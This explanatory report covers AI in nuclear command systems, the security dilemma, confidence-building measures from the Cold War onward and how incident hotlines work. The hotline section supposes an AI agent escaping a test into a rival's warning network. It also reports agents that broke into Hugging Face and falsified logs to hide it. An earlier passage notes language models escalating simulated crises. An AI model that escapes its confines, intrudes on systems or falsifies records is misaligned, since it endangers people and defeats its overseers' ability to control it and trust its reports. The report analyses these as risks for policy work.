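# AI and nuclear security: cooperation between rival states, confidence-building measures and their limits

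## Nuclear security, command systems and where AI enters

Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to the theft, sabotage, unauthorised access or illegal transfer of nuclear material, facilities and weapons. Officials also use the term more loosely to mean a state's safe control of its own nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Several of them are military rivals, and India and Pakistan fought a brief conflict in May 2025. But rivals share an interest in each other's nuclear security, since a state that loses track of its plutonium, or fires a missile because a sensor failed, endangers everyone within reach. That interest led to hotlines, advance notices, visits and promises of restraint, many of them during the Cold War, which diplomats call confidence-building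 measures.

Artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly software that learns patterns from data, complicates nuclear security because nuclear-armed states also want it for their armed forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) reported that all nine of these states are modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI, which they hope will bring faster decisions and more autonomous weapons.

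### Theft, accident and false alarm

Anyone who wants to build a nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and stealing either would avoid the work of producing it. The world held about 1,240 tonnes of the uranium and 565 tonnes of the plutonium in 2025, according to figures from the International Panel on Fissile Materials that SIPRI (2026) reprints. Only some 170 tonnes, less than a tenth of the total, count as safeguarded or monitored. Safeguards are the inspections, measurements and cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that no state diverts civil material to weapons. About 1,240 tonnes of the two materials together are in weapons or in stocks available for them, and a further 395 tonnes are outside both the weapons stocks and the safeguards. Outsiders therefore depend on the owners' own guards and bookkeeping for most of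 the world's bomb material. Monitoring can also stop. The Israeli and US attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 led to the end of continuous IAEA monitoring there.

A different danger is that a finished weapon goes off by accident, or that a crew or an intruder uses one without a valid order. Locks, codes and drills are meant to prevent both. The margin for error they leave depends partly on how close to launch a state keeps its weapons. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, nearly all of them Russian or American.

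Locks and codes cannot stop a leader from deliberately ordering a launch based on wrong information, because the order is genuine and the weapon works as designed. The standard example of this danger is from 1983, when the Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, trace the alarm to a malfunction in Oko, an early-warning system that was already partly automated. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

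AI bears on theft mainly through the equipment that watches over sites and material. Its bearing on false alarms runs through the command system.

### From sensor to order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold nuclear orders. The American system is the best documented. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a US lieutenant general, distinguishes the president's authority over nuclear operations from the equipment and people that put it into effect, and lists five functions from US doctrine: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces.

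Much of this happens long before a crisis. Military commands propose and vet targets, planners turn them into options, and crews train and maintain the weapons. Satellites and radars pick up the first signs of a possible attack, and analysts compare reports from different sensors before an assessment goes to the president. The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and senior commanders may advise, but the president alone decides. The order then travels over protected communications to the crews. The same channels must also carry any order to stop or to disable a weapon. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan points out that far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could.

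Other states organise their command systems differently and publish less about them. In China, warning data probably flows to regional command posts, while a nuclear order would most likely pass from the top military leadership straight to the launch units, according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), which relies largely on outside research for China. India has said officially that only a political council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Russia's November 2024 doctrine lists receiving data on missile launches among the factors that bear on a nuclear decision.

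Leaders in a nuclear crisis may have days or weeks to deliberate, or only minutes if their state plans to launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles before the attacker's warheads land. The United States keeps this option, and outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms. American officials say China may be moving the same way. Neighbouring states can have even less time. Su and colleagues cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds in May 2025 to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

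### What governments have said about AI, and what analysts infer

Public evidence on AI in these systems is uneven. Some comes from official statements, and much more comes from contracts, technical journals and press reports.

| Function | Official statements and programmes | Reports and inference |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | China's November 2025 white paper names early warning as a nuclear capability, without tying AI to it | A Chinese state firm began work in 2015 on deep learning and on combining data from several radars (Saalman) |
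| Intelligence analysis | The Pentagon's Project Maven uses software that interprets images (Shanahan) | China has fitted observation satellites with AI to identify objects (Saalman) |
| Decision support | US Strategic Command says AI will speed up human decisions | Chinese military researchers reportedly use AI in simulated battles (Saalman) |
| Communications | No specific use announced by the three powers | US radio terminals and related NC3 equipment may include AI (Saalman) |
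| Cyber defence | US Strategic Command calls for strong protection of NC3, without saying that AI provides it | A Chinese military unit reportedly ordered an AI platform for sensing cyber threats in 2020 (Saalman) |
| Guarding of sites | China's 2017 AI plan supports "intelligent security platforms" for nuclear power | Details of actual use are scarce |

The United States has said the most about AI in its nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, which runs those forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that there were opportunities to bring machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture", but that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. A separate strategy from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, covers design, manufacture and the inspection of ageing stock, all far removed from any launch decision. On equipment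 closer to command, Saalman writes only that reports indicate where AI may be in use. The Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is uncertain how much of the 2022 policy still guides the Pentagon.

China publishes a good deal about AI but much less about its nuclear command. Its November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "relevant weapon systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Nearly everything more specific comes from secondary sources, which need careful reading. A purchase contract proves that a unit wanted a product, but not that the product works or has any connection with the nuclear forces. Some of Saalman's entries are conditional, such as the suggestion that pattern recognition would help the DF-26 missile hit moving ships.

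The record is thinnest on Russia, for which Su and colleagues found no clear official position. Their best evidence is a newspaper interview from December 2024 in which Colonel General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He also indicated that his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations and had not yet fully studied it. One commander's remark is weaker than a declared policy, and the word "currently" does not rule out a later change. According to SIPRI, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use.

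Specialists disagree about how close AI is to nuclear command and control. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Cotton's testimony six months earlier is hard to reconcile with that unless "directly" has a narrow meaning. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) asserted that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control, but he cited no source. According to The News (2026), a Pakistani newspaper, SIPRI writes in its latest yearbook that AI probably remains confined to support work such as maintenance and monitoring. The public record fits this last view better. AI is used around the command system, and American officials have said they want to bring it closer, but nobody has shown that it issues warnings or takes part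 in launches. Su and colleagues likewise note that AI has "not yet" had a direct association with the warning systems that launch on warning would require.

### How an error could reach a leader

AI can affect a nuclear decision even when it is not part of the command system. An analyst might use a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) to summarise reports on an adversary's troop movements. The summary goes into a wider assessment, which shapes a briefing for the president, and by then no one remembers that a machine drafted part of it. Shanahan thinks such indirect use is almost certain, and he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that feed nuclear planning.

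A human at the end of the chain may not catch the mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts. Stress and time pressure make this bias worse, and a launch-on-warning decision involves a great deal of both. Su and colleagues also describe a slower form, in which operators come to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgement. Kimball worries that a commander who picks from a menu drawn up by an algorithm may never think of an option that is missing from it.

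The case for using AI in early warning is that it could sort sensor data much faster than people can and so give leaders more time. Whether they would get that time depends on how often the system is wrong. Tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks usually makes it raise more false alarms. There is also very little data to train it on, because states have gone through few nuclear crises and every warning of a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

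Another problem is that language models have escalated simulated crises, in some runs as far as nuclear use. Saalman links this to training texts that contain more about how conflicts escalate than about how they de-escalate. One of the studies she cites, by Rivera and colleagues, appeared in June 2024, so it tested models several generations older than those of late 2026. Its results are a reason to test current systems but a poor guide to how those systems would behave.

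### The security dilemma

Much of the pressure to adopt AI anyway comes from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look to its rival like preparations for an attack.

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by keeping a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could hit back. China and Russia hide part of that force on mobile launchers. If the United States trained software to find these launchers in satellite images, it would see this as prudent, because knowing where the missiles are would help limit the damage in a war. China, however, would see preparation for destroying them first. Researchers at Tsinghua University described this worry in 2018 and attributed it to Russia as well.

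The threatened state can build more silos, move its launchers more often, or prepare to launch on warning, but each of these steps alarms the other side. SIPRI reports that by January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields. American officials have cited the growth in silos as a sign that China may be preparing to launch on warning. A 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American warheads, warned that AI and better sensors could also expose US missile submarines, and suggested looking into mobile land-based missiles as a supplement.

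Not everyone expects AI to make matters worse. The Tsinghua researchers also argued that where rivals distrust each other, better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information, and that states could strengthen their silos against attack. Shanahan accepts that improved warning may help in some circumstances, but he expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI shortens decisions or pushes people out of them. Much depends on whether a rival can tell what a system is for. Software that detects launches and software that searches for launchers may use the same satellites, and outsiders can see little of either. Shanahan adds that the belief that a state is handing nuclear decisions to machines could be destabilising, even if it is wrong. States could in principle reduce this danger by sharing more information with each other.

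### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

They have fewer ways of doing so than a year ago. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It was the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries, and its transparency measures had given each some view of the other's arsenal. In May the members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty met to review it. Under that treaty most states forgo nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed final document, the third in a row to end that way. Kimball complained in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear matters since New START lapsed.

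The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the margins of an Asia-Pacific economic summit. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) appeared the same day. The official Chinese text has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, international courts and, last, nuclear weapons. In the nuclear paragraph, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on keeping such weapons from spreading to other states.

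The declaration does not mention AI or set a date, venue or level for the talks. The old dispute over warhead numbers also remains. SIPRI puts total inventories at about 5,420 warheads for Russia, 5,042 for the United States and 620 for China, and Beijing still insists that the other two make deep cuts before it accepts any limits, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Xi Jinping also proposed a crisis-communication mechanism among the three powers at the meeting, but the published declaration omits it.

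## How a confidence-building measure is meant to work

A crisis line of the kind Xi proposed at Shenzhen would be a confidence-building measure (CBM), a usually voluntary step that makes a state's conduct easier for a rival to understand without limiting its forces. Such steps attract more interest now that the treaties have lapsed. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the treaty-based approach of the superpower era is unlikely to return in a world of three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. Concern about AI, by contrast, has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside the usual arms control formats.

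Under arms control, states agree not to develop, build, field or use certain kinds of weapons, or to stay below an agreed number. A CBM leaves arsenals alone and is meant to change what each side knows about the other. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, uses the scholar Marie-France Desjardins's list of four kinds of CBM: exchanging information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing on "rules of the road" for military forces, and limiting readiness and operations. Limits on operations come close to arms control because they restrict what a state may do with its forces, but a state that promises not to mass troops near a border keeps the troops and can send them back.

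Most CBMs work by reducing uncertainty about intentions. A government that sees 20,000 foreign soldiers moving towards its border cannot easily tell an exercise from the start of an invasion, but an announcement six weeks earlier makes the harmless explanation more likely. Regular announcements also create a record of what is normal, so an unannounced movement stands out. The announcements help even if neither side trusts the other, because analysts can check them against satellite images. The forms, deadlines and meetings also give officials a routine, so a colonel who needs an explanation knows which office to ask and expects an answer.

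### Helsinki and Stockholm

Europe offers a detailed model. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1 August 1975, 35 countries (the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania) promised to announce large military manoeuvres in advance. In 1986, the same countries agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm. Both sets of promises were politically but not legally binding. The table draws on the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), which gives the text of the later rules and a summary of the earlier ones.

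| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice of landings and parachute drops | Same rule as other manoeuvres | 42 days, from 3,000 troops |
| Foreign observers | Invitation voluntary | Invitation compulsory from 17,000 troops, or 5,000 for landings and drops |
| Yearly calendar | None | Due by 15 November for the following year |
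| Very large exercises | No special rule | Above 40,000 troops, only if announced a year ahead; above 75,000, two years ahead |
| Inspection | None | On demand, with no right of refusal |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from the European borders | As far as the Urals |

The calendar and the thresholds set a baseline. If 50,000 troops took part in an exercise missing from the calendar, their government had broken its promise on the first day, and others could say so without guessing at its motives.

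A government that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a named area, giving its reasons. The host could dispute the reasons but could not delay the visit by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours of the request and admit the team within 36. Up to four inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Escorts accompanied them, and the host could close off military installations and other sensitive points, though not to hide an exercise. The inspecting government sent its report to all the participating states. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

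The rules had a gap for exercises that commanders called without warning their own troops. The state had to announce such an exercise only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Governments had a reason to protect these alerts, because armies use them to test their readiness, but a surprise attack would look much the same in its first hours.

### When a friendly act is worth believing

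Notices and visits reassure a rival only if they reveal something about the state behind them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains why in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A government does not know whether its rival wants only to be safe or would exploit any weakness. A friendly gesture from the rival helps it judge only if a hostile state would have been less willing to make the same gesture. The gesture must therefore give up or risk enough to discourage a hostile state from copying it, but not so much that a benign state that is still afraid would feel too exposed to make it. Kydd saw such signals in Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions of the late 1980s, including the troop cuts he announced in 1988 without asking for any in return.

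How much a government learns when a rival takes a confidence-building step depends on how likely a hostile state would be to take the same step. Suppose, for illustration, that a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hostile, and that a benign rival would take the step with probability 0.9. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would be benign, and 45 of those would take the step. If a hostile state would take it with probability 0.6, 30 of the 50 hostile rivals would do so too. Of the 75 rivals that acted, 30 would be hostile, so the chance of hostility falls from 50% to 40%. If a hostile state would act with probability 0.1, only five hostile rivals would do so, and the chance falls to 10% (five out of 50). If hostile and benign states were equally likely to act, the chance would stay at 50% and the government would learn nothing.

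The general formula is Bayes' rule. With *p* for the initial chance of hostility, *h* for the probability that a hostile state acts and *b* for the probability that a benign one does:

chance of hostility after the act = *p* × *h* ÷ (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

A refusal is also informative. If hostile states act with probability 0.6, 20 hostile rivals and five benign ones hold back, so a refusal raises the chance of hostility to 80%. If hostile states act with probability 0.1, a refusal raises it to 90%.

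The Stockholm talks fit this account. For the first eighteen months the Soviet Union and its allies argued for declarations, while the NATO countries wanted concrete measures. NATO would have learned little from a declaration of peaceful intent, because a Soviet government planning an attack would gladly have signed one too. Such a government would have had much to lose by admitting foreign officers at 36 hours' notice. In the late summer of 1986 Moscow accepted inspection, which a hostile state would probably have avoided.

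No intelligence service can supply the probabilities the model requires, and an official who already distrusts the rival can always argue that a clever enemy would have made the same gesture. The model also includes only two fixed types of government, whereas real governments contain factions and change leaders, and a state may have aggressive aims toward one neighbour and none toward another. The calculation works only if everyone can see whether the rival did what it promised.

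It also treats a CBM purely as evidence about motives, although some measures help two states that are sure of each other's hostility. Horowitz and Scharre describe the United States and the Soviet Union this way after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both accepted that war might come but wanted any war to result from a decision rather than an accident or misunderstanding. A hotline serves that purpose whatever each side thinks of the other.

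### The measures proposed for AI

Horowitz and Scharre looked for AI measures that would draw on this shared interest. Governments could publish principles for the responsible use of military AI, encourage academics from rival countries to meet, let their armed forces talk directly, or sign a code of conduct. To discourage armies from rushing untested systems into service, governments could publicly emphasize the importance of testing, describe their testing procedures without revealing what the systems can do, agree on common standards, and share civilian research on AI safety. They could also set rules of the road for drones and other autonomous craft, mark them to show how autonomous they are, and bar them from certain areas. Horowitz and Scharre note drawbacks to nearly every measure. For example, a state that holds back because it trusts a code of conduct is at a disadvantage if its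 rival cheats.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the large general-purpose models that companies build. It came out of a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at Berkeley. The measures it lists are crisis hotlines, the sharing of incident reports, "system cards" that describe a model's abilities and limits, labels that show where content came from, joint attempts to find a model's flaws, and shared data sets and tests. Unlike with the Cold War measures, companies would have to carry out many of these steps.

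*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) deals directly with AI in nuclear command systems. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored the study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank. The team held round tables, two workshops and a table-top exercise, and brought together AI researchers and officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office. In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. They first considered whether to bring AI into the nuclear command system, then faced a rival trying to match or outdo them. Later rounds merged several sources of data into one stream, fed that stream into decision-support software, exposed the software to attack, and finally added a tool for choosing targets.

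The players trusted human advisers more than the software, which is the reverse of automation bias. They feared that a rival would skip testing to catch up, and that an attacker might have corrupted their own data. Most had few objections to a program for reducing casualties, but one that analysed the risk of escalation was much more controversial. Some were willing to leave the systems running during a crisis to see how well they performed, but not to rely on them. Wehsener and colleagues suspect that unfamiliarity explains part of this distrust. Their study appeared in February 2023, and officials who have used AI at work since then might well react differently.

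The team sorted its proposals into four groups: limits on AI in weapons and command systems, standards for safe and responsible use, better crisis communication, and education and the exchange of knowledge. It placed versions of twelve measures on a scale from less effort and international collaboration to more. For crisis communication, the scale runs from an American ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident with an AI weapon to the American president discussing it with the Russian and Chinese leaders on a shared hotline. For testing, it runs from one official's promise of internal standards to a multilateral agreement with inspections. The scale doesn't measure usefulness, so a measure that takes a lot of effort might still do little to prevent war. Even an easy measure might be unacceptable to China or Russia, which had largely stayed away from talks on the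 subject.

Governments have since tried several of these ideas. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in 2023. Neither China nor Russia joined at the time, but sixty countries have endorsed it, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* counts it as an existing confidence-building measure. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen military talks and begin a dialogue on AI between their governments, Lawfare reported. A year later, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

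The newest steps date from Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, and a channel for reporting incidents (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Outside government, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants recently proposed a military hotline and red lines around nuclear systems, without official endorsement (The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

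The proposed agreement on autonomous craft has moved much less. It would fill a gap in the 1972 naval rules. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* explains that those rules did not cover a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an uncrewed aircraft. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the charity's $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement is feasible. One participant in a workshop on the subject thought that people had spent more hours on these measures that day than in all the time before it. Inspected testing standards are not part of the September 2026 arrangements either. AI companies publish system cards, but they write them for customers, researchers and regulators, not to reassure foreign military leaders.

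Most of the measures governments have adopted therefore come from the easier end of IST's scale. By Kydd's test, a statement of principle or an agreement to talk reveals little about a state's intentions, because a hostile state could make one too. A channel for discussing incidents could still be useful if a system malfunctions and both governments want to avoid a fight over it.

### Whether such measures work

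Ashford (2021), in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals*, calls confidence-building measures a successful part of American strategy in the Cold War. She recommends them again as a way to lower tensions while hedging against the chance that a rival is aggressive. But fear of retaliation also restrained the superpowers throughout the Cold War, so it is hard to tell how much the notices and hotlines added. China Focus' *Finding Firmer Ground* considers dialogues, direct communication links and risk reduction centres for use between the United States and China, partly because they had been effective in the Cold War. Starting from successes is a reasonable way to look for models, but it cannot show how much the measures helped, because a test would also have to include the failures.

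The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, so in 1986 its members agreed to send one another yearly declarations about matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In most years since then, fewer than half of the members have sent a declaration, and the share rose to only a little over half in the early 2020s. Because nobody checks the declarations, a violator can submit one as easily as any other member. The Soviet Union took part in the first years while secretly running a very large germ weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992.

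CBMs on the border between India and China have had more mixed results. Several were in place in 2020 but did not prevent that year's clashes. Yet both armies generally refrained from using firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably kept the death toll down. They are less encouraging about CBMs in cyberspace, where governments could not agree on basic definitions and some preferred to keep their freedom of action.

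Ceasefires allow a more systematic comparison. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Virginia Page Fortna (2003) used statistics on wars between states to test whether a ceasefire's terms affected how long peace lasted. Strong terms might merely reflect a peace that would have held anyway, so she controlled for factors such as how deadly the war was, how decisively it ended and the relative strength of the two sides. Peace still lasted longer under stronger agreements. The terms that mattered included demilitarised zones, guarantees from outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. All of these require far more than an exchange of information, so her results lend only indirect support to the lighter measures now proposed for AI.

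Many sceptics suspect that confidence-building measures succeed only where relations are already improving. The Stockholm conference is good evidence for their view. It opened in January 1984, and delegates spent a year and a half arguing about its purpose. Serious work began at the end of 1985, around the time Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva. According to the State Department's summary, their summit gave the talks political impetus. The new leadership in Moscow probably explains more of the outcome than anything the negotiators did.

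Washington and Moscow agreed on the hotline in June 1963, when they had little trust in each other but had been frightened by the Cuban Missile Crisis less than a year earlier. A hotline requires only a shared fear of accidents, whereas a government that admits foreign inspectors must have decided that it can live with what they will see. States that are already on better terms are also easier to reassure. If the initial chance of hostility is 90% instead of 50%, a step that hostile states take with probability 0.6 lowers it only to about 86%, and even a step they take with probability 0.1 leaves it at 50%. Rivals in a very bad relationship would need several steps of the second kind in a row to reassure each other, and these are the steps they are least inclined to take.

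A confidence-building measure cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. The Vienna Document, which succeeded the Stockholm rules, was still in force when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Western governments had watched the troops gather for months, and better notices would not have changed Russia's plans.

Lonergan treats the September 2026 arrangements as CBMs because they do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance of AI power or include any means of enforcement or verification. She thinks American and Soviet experience during the Cold War can help somewhat in judging their prospects, but that both the geopolitical setting and the nature of AI bring new challenges and opportunities. The American and Chinese governments both fear how AI might affect nuclear decisions, and China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalation in a 2021 position paper. But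 China's leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may have different dangers in mind when they agree to discuss AI's risks.

The Cold War comparison is useful even where AI differs. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and found that they often use it to learn what will not carry over. One difference is the number of rivals. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) describes a shift from a nuclear order led by two powers to a less stable one with three, in which an understanding between any two may worry the third. Another difference is that the Stockholm rules relied on counts of soldiers and tanks, which observers could see. Before Washington and Beijing could exchange similar notices about AI, they would have to agree on which systems or incidents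 to report, and neither could verify the other's list by satellite.

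## Hotlines and warnings about incidents

Warning a rival about a single event requires less of a government than listing its AI systems. The government only has to say, in time, that something has gone wrong and that it meant no attack. But the warning still depends on six steps. Someone must notice the event, find out what happened, get permission to tell the rival and send the message, and then the rival must believe it and act on it. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the warning would succeed only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

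### From the event to the reply

Suppose an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from a test at an American company and enters a Chinese network that carries missile-warning data. The company may take days to notice. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster, falsified logs to hide the break-in. OpenAI did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until a week after the attack ended.

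Chinese technicians might spot the intruder sooner, but they could not tell its purpose from the traffic. The Americans would have to find out whether the agent had malfunctioned or an outsider had hijacked it. They would also have to rule out a secret operation by one of their own intelligence agencies, and the officials on duty might lack the clearance to ask about one.

Getting permission to warn the other side can take still longer, because officers who have lost control of a weapon must first tell their superiors, who have their own reasons to wait. On 9 March 2022 an Indian unit accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan about seven minutes later. The unit must have known at once that it had launched the missile. A telephone line has connected the two armies' operations directors since 1971, yet India admitted the accident only on 11 March, after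 Pakistan's military had described the flight to the press. A 2007 agreement obliges the two countries to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons, but it did not apply to a conventional missile.

To warn a rival about an incident, a government needs a working line, translators and a duty officer at the other end who knows whom to alert. The rival must then decide whether to believe a claim that an attacker would also make. It must also pass the news to the crews watching the event on their screens.

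A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. One fired from a submarine near the coast may need only about ten. Detecting the launch, assessing it and gathering advisers take up part of that time, so a president may have well under ten minutes to decide. Nobody could investigate a runaway AI agent, clear a message about it and persuade a rival in ten minutes. A warning can help during a missile alert only if officials prepared most of it beforehand, for instance by announcing a test launch the previous day. Otherwise, it is useful in crises that build over hours or days, where it may arrive before anyone goes on alert.

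### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, a teleprinter link by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. They chose text over voice so that leaders could think before answering and translators could work from a written page. Operators test the line around the clock.

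American and Soviet leaders first relied on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Washington ordered carrier aircraft to the scene. Soviet commanders could have taken the planes for the start of an American intervention. About three hours after the attack began, Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. The warning worked despite the delay, and it helped that the two leaders were already writing to each other about the war.

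The hotline has also carried falsehoods. In December 1979 Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had killed the head of that government two days earlier.

A September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union requires each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning system, and signs of interference with that system, if they could create a risk of nuclear war. The interference clause, as written, could cover an AI agent inside a warning network, but China is not a party to the agreement.

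Each government judges for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report, and few want to tell an enemy that their warning system is unreliable. On 9 November 1979 a training tape made screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado show a large Soviet attack. Brezhnev protested to Carter within days, apparently because he had learned of the alarm from the press. No public record shows that Moscow told Washington about the false alarm Petrov dealt with in 1983.

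The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a more common danger. American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's bows, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and forbade simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of activities that would endanger shipping. Complaints went through naval attachés, and the two navies met every year to review them.

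Accounts of the agreement usually give more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the mid-1970s. These figures are rough and depend on what the navies chose to call serious. Better relations could also explain the fall, since the two governments signed the agreement one day before their first treaty on strategic arms. The American withdrawal from Vietnam eased the crowding in Asian waters, and the Soviet navy was building a costly ocean-going fleet that it did not want to damage.

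But incidents did not return to their old level when relations collapsed after 1979. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in the 1980s that they were still far less frequent than in the 1960s, which suggests that better relations were not the whole explanation. Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article "A Quiet Success for Arms Control" attributed the agreement's success partly to both navies' interest in protecting their ships and to the lack of publicity around their meetings. The agreement could do little to prevent collisions that a government wanted. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow rejected Washington's claim to a right of passage through Soviet waters.

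In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff there exchange routine notices day and night, which leaves the hotline free for leaders. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine, and states the planned date, launch area and impact area. The centres also carried more than 25,000 notices under New START. When Russia suspended its participation in that treaty in 2023, it said it would continue to announce launches under the 1988 agreement.

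The link was still working in November 2024, when the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia. That month, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile's range was too short for the 1988 agreement to apply, but the Kremlin said that an automatic warning had gone to Washington 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief notice. Moscow had an obvious interest in preventing American officers from mistaking a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

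A government can also receive a notice and fail to pass it to the people who need it. In December 1994 Norway told its neighbours, including Russia, that scientists would soon launch a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Nobody in Moscow told the crews of the early-warning radars. On 25 January 1995 the crews saw a rocket climb from the Norwegian coast on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal through which a Russian president can authorise a launch. The rocket fell into the sea near Svalbard about 24 minutes after launch.

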